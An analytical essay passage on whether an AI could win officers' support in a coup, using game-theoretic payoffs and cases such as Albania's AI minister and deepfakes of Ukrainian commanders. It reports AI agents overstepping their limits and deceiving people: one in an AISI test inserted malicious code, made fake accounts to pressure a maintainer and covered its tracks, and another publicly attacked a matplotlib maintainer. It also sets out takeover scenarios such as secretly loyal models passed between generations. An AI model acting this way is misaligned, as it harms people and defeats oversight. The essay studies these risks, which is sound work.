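This distrust makes the neutral commander less willing to join. Originally, joining a winning coup left him 4 better off than staying out, 2 from promotion and 2 from avoiding punishment, while joining a failed one left him 6 worse off. If he doesn't believe the AI's promise of promotion, he expects to gain only the 2 from avoiding punishment. Joining is then worth −6(1 − *p*) on average and staying out −2*p*, so he joins only if 8*p* exceeds 6, which raises the threshold for *p* from 0.6 to 0.75.

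If he also thinks the AI will not punish those who stayed out, he loses nothing by staying out, whether the coup succeeds or fails. Joining is still worth −6(1 − *p*), which is below zero for any *p* under 1, so he does better to stay in barracks unless the coup is certain to succeed.

| What the commander believes | Gain from having joined the winner | Chance of success he needs | Strongest government that falls |
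|---|---|---|---|
| Promises and threats | 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Threats only | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | Certainty | 0 |

The last column applies the global game from earlier, which implies that an actor with no credibility at all can topple only a government that would have collapsed anyway.

Cascades are even more vulnerable to disbelief. If the ten commanders who earlier joined one after another do not believe the promise of promotion, the second commander's threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.125. He sees only one battalion out of ten in the street, so he does not join, and the coup stops with the first commander.

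An AI's threats might be easier to make credible than its promises, because an officer can easily imagine a system that forgets nothing and holds his messages. If he expected no reward for joining but a loss of 8 for staying out of a winning coup, he would join once he put the chance of success above 6/14, or about 0.43, a lower threshold than with an ordinary human plotter. But, as with Capozza's vindictive junta, that holds only if he believes the AI's promise to spare those who join.

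The Romanian Front could make such a promise, partly because it clearly needed the army. General Victor Stănculescu, who had been involved in repressing protesters in Timișoara, became a minister before the end of the year. Romanian courts did not convict him over the shootings until almost two decades later.

### Being entitled to lead, or one of the group

Some of the Spanish officers Juan Carlos telephoned did not much like democracy, but they had other reasons to listen to him. The 1978 constitution made him supreme commander, General Franco had chosen him as his successor, and he had trained with the army, the navy and the air force. An officer who cared about none of this could still assume that it mattered to his colleagues.

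Myerson explains how such recognition can settle disputes without force. Two peasants arrive at the same ripe field. If one claims it and the other defers, the first gains *r* and the second gets nothing. If both claim, they fight and each loses *k*. With nobody to guide them, each might claim with probability *r*/(*r* + *k*), and the losses from fighting would cancel their gains on average. If a recognised leader names one of them, that peasant claims because he expects the other to defer, and the other defers because he expects a fight if he doesn't. The leader needs no police because each peasant expects the other to obey.

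The algebra doesn't require the leader to be human, and a traffic light does much the same job. Myerson writes that this power could belong to any individual, as long as both peasants understand who has jurisdiction over them. He uses "legitimacy" for whatever gives somebody that position, and it may have little to do with merit. The Roman historian Tacitus reported that German warriors would follow a boy who had inherited the right to lead. On this view, an AI could fill the role if a society came to accept it as leader. The sceptic's fourth premise then describes a present custom that can change.

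Experiments show that recommendations coordinate people mainly when each person expects the others to follow them. The economists Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma had volunteers play a game like the peasants' and privately recommended a move to each player. Players would have earned more by following the recommendations, but they were reluctant to follow some of them when facing other people. They did follow them when facing computerised opponents that always obeyed, so doubt about the other player had held them back. Officers who received excellent advice from an AI would still doubt whether the others would follow it.

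A 2013 experiment at the University of Manitoba suggests that some people will take orders from a machine, though less readily than from a person. Volunteers had to rename computer files by hand, a task designed to be unbearable, while an experimenter pressed them to go on. After 80 minutes, 86 per cent of those with a human experimenter were still working, compared with 46 per cent of those with a small humanoid robot.

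Danger may make people more willing to follow a machine. Researchers at Georgia Tech set off a smoke alarm and filled a corridor with artificial smoke while a robot offered to lead people out. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. A coup is more like the corridor than the renaming task, since nobody knows what is going on and there is little time to find out. But somebody responsible for the building had apparently approved the robot as a guide, and no rival guide was pointing the other way. Both experiments predate today's chatbots, and no participant in either faced a risk like a court martial.

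Albania has gone further than any other country in giving public office to an AI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister who would make public tenders incorruptible. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the presidential decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella, but made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, since the constitution requires a minister to be a natural person. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, concluded that the system was "not really part of the government".

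Diella's appearance in parliament showed how little authority the office had. Rama told deputies that Diella could address them only during his own speaking time, according to the text published by the Albanian Council of Ministers. An avatar in traditional dress then spoke for three minutes from two large screens. Semini (2025) reports in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* that opposition members banged their tables, the session ended after 25 minutes, and the government's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber while the opposition boycotted the ballot.

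The avatar's speech presented having "no personal ambition or interests" as a qualification that offset its lack of citizenship. That might be a virtue in a procurement official, but it is a handicap in a leader who asks for support in return for promised rewards, because Myerson's captains rely on the ruler wanting to keep what he has. The scene in the chamber also did harm, because legitimacy in Myerson's sense requires each person to know that the others accept the leader, and everyone present saw that a large part of parliament did not.

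Nor did the title later give Diella any authority. DW reported in 2026 that Diella was technically still a chatbot, although it had won an innovation award at a summit in Dubai that February. An IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, told the broadcaster there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. By then prosecutors were investigating the agency that built it. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that prosecutors accused senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders, but that nobody had been indicted and Diella's development was not among the suspect contracts. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony on the first anniversary of the appointment. About a week later, Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had been the first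 country to introduce such an "instrument" of artificial intelligence, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

Diella is a weak test of what an AI could become, because the government never let it make decisions that people had to obey. An AI that had allocated housing or settled tax disputes under its own name for ten years, with general acceptance, would be closer to the leader in Myerson's fields. The case does show that a ruler's announcement alone cannot confer standing, since people still asked who was behind the avatar, and the answer was in the decree.

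### Being known to be immovable

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, suggests another way to become a focal point, which depends less on rank. He distinguishes a person who backs a cause because it is likely to win from one who would go on fighting for it alone. Others can usually tell the two apart, and they discount the first because he will leave when the odds change. The second may never have to fight alone, because once everyone knows that he would, they have to plan around him.

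On the night of Spain's 1981 coup attempt, Juan Carlos sent Milans del Bosch a message swearing that he would neither abdicate nor leave Spain, and warning that anyone who rebelled would be responsible for a new civil war. This ruled out the king quietly accepting a new government, the outcome many hesitant officers would have found easiest to live with.

An AI has some of what officers need from a leader, since it doesn't tire and has no family to threaten. But people know that developers can retrain an AI, change its instructions or withdraw it, and anyone who has used a chatbot has probably seen one abandon a correct answer under mild pressure. An officer would therefore think the people who control the AI are the ones who have to stand firm.

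An AI beyond anyone's control would avoid that objection but face another. Officers can live with a stubborn king because they know roughly what he wants and can expect him to die one day. A permanent ruler whom nobody can correct is harder to accept, and the commander's payoffs can include this reluctance. Suppose he is as reluctant to serve a machine as he was to serve plotters he disliked, which lowered his payoff by 2 whatever happened. If he believes the AI's promises, his bar is 0.8. If he doesn't believe its promise of promotion, the bar rises to 1 and he never joins.

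Unwavering commitment also has to be backed by troops. Committed partisans help a coup topple a stronger government because they bring battalions, so an equally committed AI without troops would add nothing.

### What an AI could offer instead

Someone who thinks AI takeover is possible could reply that it is a mistake to judge an AI by the traits human leaders happen to have, because an AI could earn trust in other ways. Most colonels know a general only by reputation, but an AI could have a record of its conduct over years and millions of interactions. If it had always told the truth, officers might take its announcement more seriously than a politician's.

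That record would be of limited use to the AI during a coup. People would have come to trust the system because it kept to the law and did what its operators allowed, and an illegal seizure of power would break that pattern. Myerson similarly argues that when leaders who have long proclaimed obedience to a constitution violate it, their supporters may treat the violation as a betrayal of themselves.

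An AI could bind itself to its promises in ways a general cannot. Nobody can inspect a general's intentions or rerun his career, but outsiders could, in principle, examine an AI's code and instructions and run copies of it through thousands of simulated victories to see whether it keeps its promises. A third party abroad could also hold money for the AI's supporters and release it when an agreed event occurs. If any of this worked, the commander's bar would fall back towards 0.6, and perhaps below it, since human plotters are not known for keeping promises.

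Each device has a weakness, though. A capable system might recognise a simulation and behave better there than it would in power. Officers would also have to trust the inspectors, and know that other officers trusted them. Money held abroad can replace a bonus, but it cannot guarantee an officer's life or command once the AI controls the courts and the police. Secrecy is a further problem, because a commitment persuades a group of officers only when they all know about it, and a coup that many officers know about in advance seldom survives. Human plotters manage by starting with a few people who already trust one another. An AI would have to build that first group from nothing, and in Myerson's example nobody sensible joins a leader who can expect fewer than about six captains, even if he promises them the entire revenue of the state.

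Lawful changes could close some of these gaps over time. Goldstein argues that one cause of war between AI and humanity would be a shortage of shared focal points, since an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory for each side to agree to spare. To make such a war less likely, Goldstein proposes designing AI systems to resemble people more closely, and perhaps granting them territory or citizenship. These measures might well make bargains between people and AI easier to keep. They would also give AI systems some of the recognised standing they now lack. Officers who would never follow a chatbot might feel differently about an AI that was a fellow citizen, held an office and had long kept its word.

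## Borrowing a human's standing

An AI might not need to wait for citizenship or public office if it could act through people officers already listen to. According to the sceptic's fifth premise, an AI cannot borrow the four properties that lead officers to converge on someone. An AI could try to borrow them by advising someone with rank, promoting someone without it, or imitating people who never agreed to help.

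### The adviser

A general who takes advice from an AI keeps everything that makes other officers listen to him. His colleagues don't need to know that the AI exists. They would see a coup led by a general, which is the kind that succeeds most often.

The AI might help with the problem Ghana's generals faced in 1978, when none dared to ask the others whether they wanted Acheampong gone. An assistant they all used might already have had the answer. But if it told one general what another had said in confidence, it might also tell the president, so a careful officer would tell it nothing. Its private reports also wouldn't have brought the generals into one room, as Acheampong's letter did.

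The most detailed account of an AI working through a powerful person is AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a piece of fiction with endnotes. It draws heavily on a report about AI-enabled coups by Forethought, a research group. In July 2027, the chief executive of the fictional company OpenBrain fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a version of the company's AI that refuses nothing and keeps no logs. He uses it to make the company's AI systems secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes that loyalty on to the next.

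The government then sets up a committee to oversee the company, but the AI advises the committee's members too. When some of them consider taking more power, the AI exaggerates the dangers and talks them out of it. It also writes the executive's speeches, favours him on social media and sabotages his rivals at pivotal moments. An ally of his wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. He ends up as "a shogun-like figure" beside a president who has legal authority but no real power.

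Nobody in this story ever has to choose a side. The executive could probably stage a coup with the flaws his AI has hidden in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, but he doesn't because, according to an endnote, a military coup might bring a lot of needless turmoil. Officers go on obeying the president. The public learns who is in charge so gradually that the executive's dominance becomes "a joke, then a meme, then a fait accompli". That order makes sense, because a joke about the executive controlling the president works only on people who already suspect it, and everyone who hears the laughter learns that others suspect it too.

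The scenario assumes that the AI adopts the goals the executive intends, that nobody else can reliably check what its goals are, and that one company is far ahead of the rest. The AI Futures Project admits that the first two assumptions are in tension. Its team members guess that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming that the world avoids an AI takeover.

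Another weakness of the arrangement is that the figurehead's standing can be used against the person ruling through him, as happened to Japan's real shoguns. For centuries they ruled in the name of emperors who had almost no power. In January 1868, opponents of the last shogun took control of the court in Kyoto, and their troops fought at Toba and Fushimi under an imperial banner. The shogun had the larger army, yet some of his allies changed sides within days. A president with no real power can still go on television and denounce the man who controls him. The fictional executive prevents this by filling the president's staff with his own people, and he would have to do the same with every later president.

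### When the adviser and the general disagree

Egypt offers a human precedent for an unknown group borrowing a general's standing. The Free Officers, who overthrew King Farouk in July 1952, were mostly obscure men in their thirties, so they presented General Muhammad Naguib, a respected veteran, as their leader. In February 1954 Naguib fell out with Gamal Abdel Nasser, who had organised the group. Crowds and cavalry officers forced Nasser to reinstate him. But Nasser had already put a close friend in command of the armed forces, and by November Naguib was under house arrest.

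Nasser won because officers answered to him, but no officers answer to an AI that only gives advice. If the general rejects the AI's advice, the AI can appeal to the army only in its own name. It could withhold its help or threaten to reveal his secrets, but an open quarrel before the coup would probably favour the general.

An adviser seldom needs to quarrel openly, though. Suppose the general had a one in five chance of noticing each piece of slanted advice, and would dismiss the AI as soon as he noticed one. The AI would still have about a one in three chance of slanting its advice five times unnoticed. He would believe throughout that he was making the decisions. After the coup, he might also find the AI harder to dismiss, especially if it by then ran his communications and his surveillance of other officers.

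An AI with aims of its own could approach ambitious people itself, offering them help against their rivals and gaining influence from each bargain. Researchers who worry about both AI takeover and AI-enabled coups call this "divide and rule" and see a precedent in the conquistadors. The city-state of Tlaxcala supplied Hernán Cortés with thousands of warriors against its old enemy, the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan. Tlaxcala's rulers got the victory they wanted but became subjects of the king of Spain, though with privileges that other towns lacked. When they allied with Cortés, they could not know how many more Spaniards would come. The comparison overstates the AI's strength in one respect, because Cortés had soldiers of his own from the start.

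A human plotter also makes himself easier to exploit, because he cannot readily ask other people to monitor the AI when most of them would oppose the plot if they knew about it. But an AI that had the chance to keep power and instead handed it to him would have given good evidence of its loyalty.

It may be hard to tell whether a human or an AI has seized power in this way. An AI might keep a human leader in place for years because foreign governments preferred to deal with him, while he believed himself in charge. Whoever would win a serious disagreement between them holds the power, but neither may know who that is until they have one. The AI Futures Project notes that an AI serving the executive and an AI exploiting him would look basically identical from the outside, and suggests that this uncertainty might deter plotters.

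The deterrent is weakest for the people who most want to rule. Suppose an executive values ruling at 1, would lose 1 if the attempt failed, and would lose 3 if it succeeded and the AI then turned on him. If he thinks the attempt has an 80 per cent chance of success, it is worthwhile only when he is more than about 81 per cent sure that the AI is loyal. If ruling is worth 5 to him, he needs to be only about 41 per cent sure.

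Other officers would struggle to expose an AI adviser, because they would see only a colleague with unusually good judgement. The evidence would be in the general's office or at the company that made the AI. The fictional executive has to ask several employees for access and have monitoring systems switched off, and any of those employees could have talked. Rival companies later use their own AIs to test his, but by then it is too capable for them to catch. The AI Futures Project thinks a government that took the danger seriously could stop insiders from making AI loyal to them, and that this would be easier than stopping AI from acquiring harmful aims.

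### A front man with no base

The fictional executive starts with a company and weekly meetings with officials, whereas a front man in the stricter sense starts with nothing that officers respect and relies on an AI for his plans, his speeches and much of his apparent following.

Officers might accept such a person because nobody fears him. When Nasser died in 1970, his powerful lieutenants let Anwar Sadat become president partly because they thought that he was weak and that they could manage him. Myerson's theory explains the appeal, since a leader whom his captains can remove has good reason to keep his word to them. But seven months later Sadat had those lieutenants arrested, with help from the commander of his guard.

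A front man with a hidden AI would resemble Sadat, with the AI in place of the guard commander. Officers would accept him because they could remove him, while the AI worked to make him impossible to remove. If they discovered what the AI was doing in time, they would no longer have that reason to accept him.

Even officers who suspected nothing would discount the promises of a front man with no supporters of his own, because somebody stronger might soon replace him. If the neutral commander thinks the front man has only an even chance of lasting long enough to promote him, the chance of success the commander needs before joining the coup rises from 60 to 67 per cent.

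An AI could make a front man famous more easily than it could make him trusted. AI-made songs and videos already glorify Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso. New Lines Magazine describes one in which an imitation of the singer R. Kelly sits at a piano and prays for Traoré, between clips of Traoré leading troops. Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025) mentions fake clips of Beyoncé and Pope Leo XIV praising him. Some of these videos have drawn millions of views. But Traoré was an army captain who led soldiers in a coup in 2022, so the videos build on standing he already had. Nobody has shown that the same methods could make officers follow a man who had never commanded anyone.

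The AI could write a front man's broadcasts, but the generals would want to meet him in person, and some would want him to come without his phone, which would cut him off from the AI. They would also ask who was behind him, as people did about Albania's virtual minister. They would probably suspect a foreign intelligence service before an AI, and that suspicion would also count against him.

The arrangement's main advantage is that few people need to know about it. If each accomplice has a 5 per cent chance of giving a plot away, a plot with one accomplice stays secret 95 per cent of the time, and one with twenty does so 36 per cent of the time. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that powerful AI might largely replace a lone plotter's human allies, and that the dictators who seized power alone in the past used pawns who knew little of the plan. But a coup eventually needs officers, and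 each one the front man approaches can report him.

Exposure would do much less damage after the victory. By then, officers would expect one another to obey, so a colonel who privately learned the truth would face the same coordination problem that protects any unpopular ruler.

### Forging a commander

An AI can imitate a general without his consent. Ukraine has had more experience of this than any other country. On 6 November 2023, the armed forces' commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhny, announced that an explosive device in a birthday gift had killed his aide. The next evening, a member of parliament wrote on Facebook that the defence minister had asked President Volodymyr Zelensky to dismiss Zaluzhny, then deleted the post after 20 minutes. At 8:33 p.m. that evening, according to the Kyiv Post, a Russian channel on the messaging service Telegram posted a video in which Zaluzhny appeared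 to accuse Zelensky of killing the aide and to call on soldiers to abandon their positions and march on Kyiv.

The forgers used a real commander, a real death and a week of real rumours about a quarrel, but nobody marched. Myth Detector's *A DEEPFAKE Video Was Used to Announce Zaluzhnyi’s Ouster* reports that on 8 November, Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation announced that the video was a deepfake (a video fabricated or altered by AI) and that Zaluzhny had said no such thing. The armed forces declared that the military and political leadership was united and told people to trust only official sources, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russians spreading deepfakes with Ukraine's top officials*.

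StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking group, called the video high-quality, while DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) pointed to awkward gestures and facial expressions. Either way, it had little chance of working, because Zaluzhny was alive, in command and in daily contact with the people it addressed. Ukrainian soldiers were also facing an enemy and had a strong reason not to leave, so the video's failure is weaker evidence about an army that already wants its president gone.

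In March 2022, a forged video of Zelensky told Ukrainian troops to surrender. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that the fake was unconvincing and that Zelensky could reply quickly, but warned that later fakes might be better. Forgeries have since improved, but forgers still cannot stop the real person from replying. Plotters could do so by holding the president captive, as the Soviet committee did with Gorbachev in 1991, but they would need armed people to do it, and the forgery was meant to win those people over.

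Forgery has worked better on small audiences. Russian hackers used doctored footage of the former president Petro Poroshenko in a video call with members of Ukraine's International Legion, and got them to agree with inflammatory remarks about Zelensky. The hackers blamed a poor connection for the flaws in the picture. DFRLab, whose account covers events up to April 2024, concluded that such videos had "yet to fool a broad audience", and that forgers had probably turned to smaller audiences for this reason.

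A plotter can use a faked private call from a general to deceive one colonel, but not to coordinate several. A faked public video reaches all the colonels at once, but it also reaches the real general, his staff and fact-checkers, who may expose it. The video can easily create common knowledge that it exists, but the colonels need common knowledge that the general has joined the coup.

Easy forgery makes a general's televised claim of victory less useful to the plotters. When the neutral commander trusted such a claim, his estimate of the chance that they had won rose from 40 to about 77 per cent. If he thinks such a video would appear 80 per cent of the time even if they hadn't won, because anyone could make one, his estimate rises only to 45 per cent and he stays in barracks.

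An officer who suspects a forgery might still join the coup if he expected his colleagues to believe it. But when everyone knows that forgery is easy, each officer expects the others to be suspicious too. A public warning helps for the same reason. Every Ukrainian officer who heard the advice to trust only official sources knew that his colleagues had heard it too.

The more firmly officers follow that advice and believe only a few official channels, the more plotters gain by capturing one, much as they once gained by seizing the radio station. During the surrender hoax in 2022, hackers put the same false message on the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24.

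Officers can also check a claim by telephoning one another or the palace, as General Juste did in Spain in 1981. A forger who calls a colonel can choose the number, the time and an excuse for the bad line, but if the colonel makes the call, the forger has to control the network or the person who answers.

### Inventing support

Plotters could also invent followers, which might be dangerous. In the example of the ten commanders, the coup stalled with one battalion in the street because the second and third commanders were each waiting to see two others move. One false report of another battalion would bring both in. They would need to believe it only until they had moved, because each would then see two real battalions besides his own and have no reason to withdraw. The other seven would follow in turn.

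Fake soldiers are easier to expose than fake voters because armies keep lists of their members, and a claim about a unit can be checked with its commander. In a video from another Ukrainian case, people presented as members of the 117th Territorial Defence Brigade appealed to Zaluzhny to oust the government. The brigade replied that these people had never belonged to it, and UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, carried its denial.

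Online crowds have done no better at starting coups. Posts about a coup in Ivory Coast surged between 19 and 21 May 2025, according to the BBC's *Why 'pan-Africanist' influencers pushed rumours of a coup*. One man called on Ivorian soldiers to rise up, then posted President Alassane Ouattara's picture over gunfire from the India-Pakistan conflict. Dubawa's *Ivory Coast on fire* describes accounts sharing videos of burning buildings and huge crowds, and calls the episode an online coup that never happened.

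France had a similar experience on 9 December 2025, two days after the real attempt in Benin. A 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted an AI-made video in which journalists appeared to report that an unidentified colonel had taken power in Paris. It drew more than 12 million views. A week later, President Emmanuel Macron publicly complained that Facebook had refused to remove it because it broke no rules. The teenager deleted it himself after French journalists began contacting him, and told AFP that his money-making scheme had earned him seven euros.

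Macron's slow response made no difference to the army. An officer who believed the video would not have known whom to join, because it did not name the colonel. Anyone stationed in Paris could also see that nothing was happening. Viewers could tell from the view count that many others were watching, but most of them were not French officers.

In all these cases, people decided to deceive, but an AI model has also invented supporters without anyone telling it to. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI deliberately allowed them to use the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. In October, AISI (2026) reported that the agent had created fake accounts to pressure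 the project's maintainer into accepting the code.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) adds that the agent first researched the project's human maintainers. When somebody publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI attributes the deception to the agent's persistence with a difficult task.

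The test conditions contributed to the misbehaviour. Some of the prompts were faulty, so the agent wrongly believed that it could not solve the exercise without going outside it. But in other runs it misbehaved even though it had what it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. When AISI's researchers replayed the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues report that it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

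Anthropic (2026) describes another agent that used social pressure. When a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib rejected the agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

Neither agent had any political purpose, which is more worrying in one way, because it suggests that a model may invent supporters simply to get somebody's approval. But this is weak evidence about coups. The maintainer had to judge strangers by their accounts, the setting where invented people are easiest to pass off, and still refused. A colonel would want to know what the commander of the next regiment thought, and has probably known him for twenty years. The agents did have some success with one another. One left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

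### Genuine messages that look forged

Forgery may harm a government more by making people doubt its real messages than by deceiving them. Ali Bongo, president of Gabon, had a stroke in October 2018 and spent months abroad. The public saw only a few pictures and a silent video of him in that time. When his New Year's address appeared, critics noted that his eyes moved out of time with his jaw and that he blinked only about 13 times in two minutes. A political rival, Bruno Ben Moubamba, called it a deepfake.

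The experts Mother Jones consulted for *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the "Deepfake" Video* (2019) could not settle whether the video was a deepfake. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, thought something looked wrong, while Deeptrace Labs, a detection company, did not believe it was a deepfake. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* says forensic analysis has not shown the video to be fake, and attributes Bongo's appearance to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

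On 7 January 2019, soldiers seized the state broadcaster before dawn. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, was 26 and spoke for a movement that nobody had heard of, according to the Egmont Institute. He cited the address, but the soldiers treated it as a genuine picture of a sick man. DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019) quotes them as saying that it had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to carry out his duties. By mid-morning the authorities said they had restored order. According to The Global Observatory, the soldiers who stopped Obiang were the ones he had called on for support.

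The doubts about Bongo gave Obiang an opportunity but no standing. A video could not have removed those doubts, because the argument was about whether to believe videos. Bongo needed to appear in person, but when he came home, he stayed for one day before returning to Morocco.

Forgers can exploit this doubt. At 2:16 a.m. on the night of the first Zaluzhny video, another Telegram channel posted a second one, in which the fake general said the media had, as expected, called his appeal a deepfake. The second video gave viewers a reason to dismiss any genuine denial they heard afterward.

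The tactic is much older than AI. In 1487, rebels against Henry VII of England rallied around Lambert Simnel, a boy posing as the Earl of Warwick. Henry was holding the real earl in the Tower of London, so he brought him out and showed him to the public at St Paul's. Francis Bacon later wrote that Simnel's supporters in Ireland replied that the king had dressed up an impostor. They crowned Simnel in Dublin and invaded, and Henry had to defeat them in battle.

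Such doubt weakens the effect of a denial on the commander's estimate. Suppose again that he gives the plotters a 40 per cent chance of having won, and he now sees a loyal general deny it. If such a denial would appear 70 per cent of the time when the plotters were losing and 10 per cent of the time when they had won, his estimate falls to about 9 per cent. If he thinks a beaten government would manage to forge the denial 60 per cent of the time, his estimate falls only to 36 per cent. He stays in barracks in both cases, but he is much easier to win over in the second. To raise his estimate from 36 per cent to the 60 per cent he needs, the next piece of news would have to be only about three times as likely if the plotters had won as if they had not, compared with about 16 times as likely if he started from 9 per cent.

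Evidence that people discount real videos is mixed. The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno surveyed more than 15,000 Americans to test what happens when politicians dismiss true scandals as misinformation. The politicians gained support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. Video generators have improved a great deal since, and the respondents, unlike soldiers in a coup, were not deciding whether to risk a court martial.

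Doubt also works against the plotters, because officers will discount their claims of victory just as heavily. If nobody believes anything they see on a screen, most officers will probably wait, which helps whichever side already appears to be in control, as it helped Rawlings in 1981 and Erdoğan in 2016. Forgery is therefore most useful to plotters who already have armed people in the right places and only need to delay everyone else, and an AI with no armed supporters cannot use it that way.

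Bongo lost power in August 2023 to General Brice Oligui Nguema, the commander of his guard. From house arrest, Bongo appeared in a short video and asked his friends around the world to "make noise". The video was genuine, but the army stayed with Oligui.

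## Machine forces that need no persuading

General Oligui could ignore Bongo's video because the guards who held Bongo took their orders from Oligui. The sceptic assumes that anyone who seizes a state needs people like those guards. The first premise of the sceptic's argument is that most of the state's armed people must join in or stand aside, and part of the fifth is that an AI needs the properties that win such people over. Both premises weaken if machines can do the guards' work, because nobody has to convince a machine that others are about to change sides.

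In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case that this could happen. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. At the time, they thought such AI was far beyond anything that existed. The gap in hacking has shrunk quickly since then.

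### Three ways to do without supporters

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this check.

The simplest way for a leader to avoid having to persuade his forces is to have AI systems that openly obey him alone. A government that fears a war might buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that they follow his orders, and the makers might train them to obey both him and the law without settling which comes first. The robots might then carry out some illegal orders. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson adds that American law as written might allow such an arrangement, although he thinks it would violate the intent of the constitution, whose framers did not foresee an army of robots. A president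 who used such robots to remove the remaining checks on his power would be carrying out a self-coup.

A secret loyalty would be harder to oppose, because nobody else would know about it. Like the fictional chief executive of OpenBrain, the head of an AI company could have each generation of AI pass the loyalty on to the next, until it reached the systems that control weapons. Researchers have already trained models that hide an aim until they can act on it. But Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that it would be hard to hide in a prominent model. That could change if one company were so far ahead that its auditors had only weaker AI to test its systems with.

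The third danger is that a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use it to hack into the army's robots, or to design and build weapons in automated factories, where there are no workers who might reveal the plan.

Davidson gives two reasons why arms manufacturers do not stage coups. They need soldiers to use their weapons, and those soldiers are committed to the law. Several manufacturers also supply each army, so they would have to conspire together. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI developer would not have to conspire with other suppliers.

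### A tenth of the forces

Forethought does not think a plotter would need a fully automated army, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, found this hard to believe, since two-thirds of an army ought to beat one-third. Davidson drew on Singh's theory to answer that the two-thirds would win if they all knew they were on the same side, but a plotter with a tenth of the army can win by making his victory look settled before they find out.

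Davidson then applied the same reasoning to machines. He said that if a tenth of the AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, "that would be enough".

In a coup, inaction matters as much as support. Suppose ten equal battalions can all reach the capital, and the side with more battalions fighting for it wins. A plotter with one battalion for him and nine against him is eight behind. Getting one of the nine to stay in barracks narrows the gap by one, as much as getting an idle battalion to fight for him would. If all nine stay idle, he wins with his one battalion. If one resists, the sides are level, and if two resist, he loses.

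Human soldiers stay idle because they doubt one another, and a public signal can end that doubt quickly, as King Juan Carlos's broadcast did in Spain in 1981. A machine that stops whenever its orders conflict will stay stopped, whatever appears on television, until somebody changes its instructions. Engineers might well choose such a rule as a precaution, since few people want robots to take sides in a constitutional crisis, but it would favour whoever moved first. The opposite rule, to defend the sitting president, would defeat an outsider who controlled a tenth of the forces. It would also make the other nine-tenths serve a president who was staging a self-coup, which is one reason Forethought wants control of military AI spread among several people.

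Armed forces will probably contain both people and machines for a long time, and machines loyal to a plotter would influence the people beside them. In the earlier example of ten commanders, the coup stalled with one battalion in the street. If a loyal machine battalion replaced the second commander's, the third commander would see the two battalions he was waiting for, and the rest would follow.

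Loyal machines would also act like the partisans in the global game. If they make up a share *m* of the forces and the other commanders know it, the coup can topple governments with a strength of up to 0.4 + 0.6*m*, which is 0.55 for a quarter of the forces and 0.70 for half. Hiding the machines' loyalty avoids warning the government, but it also means they cannot encourage anyone until they move.

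### Who can still refuse

No army could yet carry out a coup with machines alone. Ukraine has gone furthest in using them in combat. In December 2024, its Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv with ground robots and aerial drones but no infantry. In July 2025, the Third Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its robots. People steered these machines remotely. Some Ukrainian drones can follow a target by themselves over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link, but a pilot usually picks the target first.

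The United States has no general ban on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's January 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review some kinds of autonomous weapon before the military develops and fields them. Forethought noted in April 2025 that military AI was built only to follow instructions, and that human operators were responsible for keeping its use legal.

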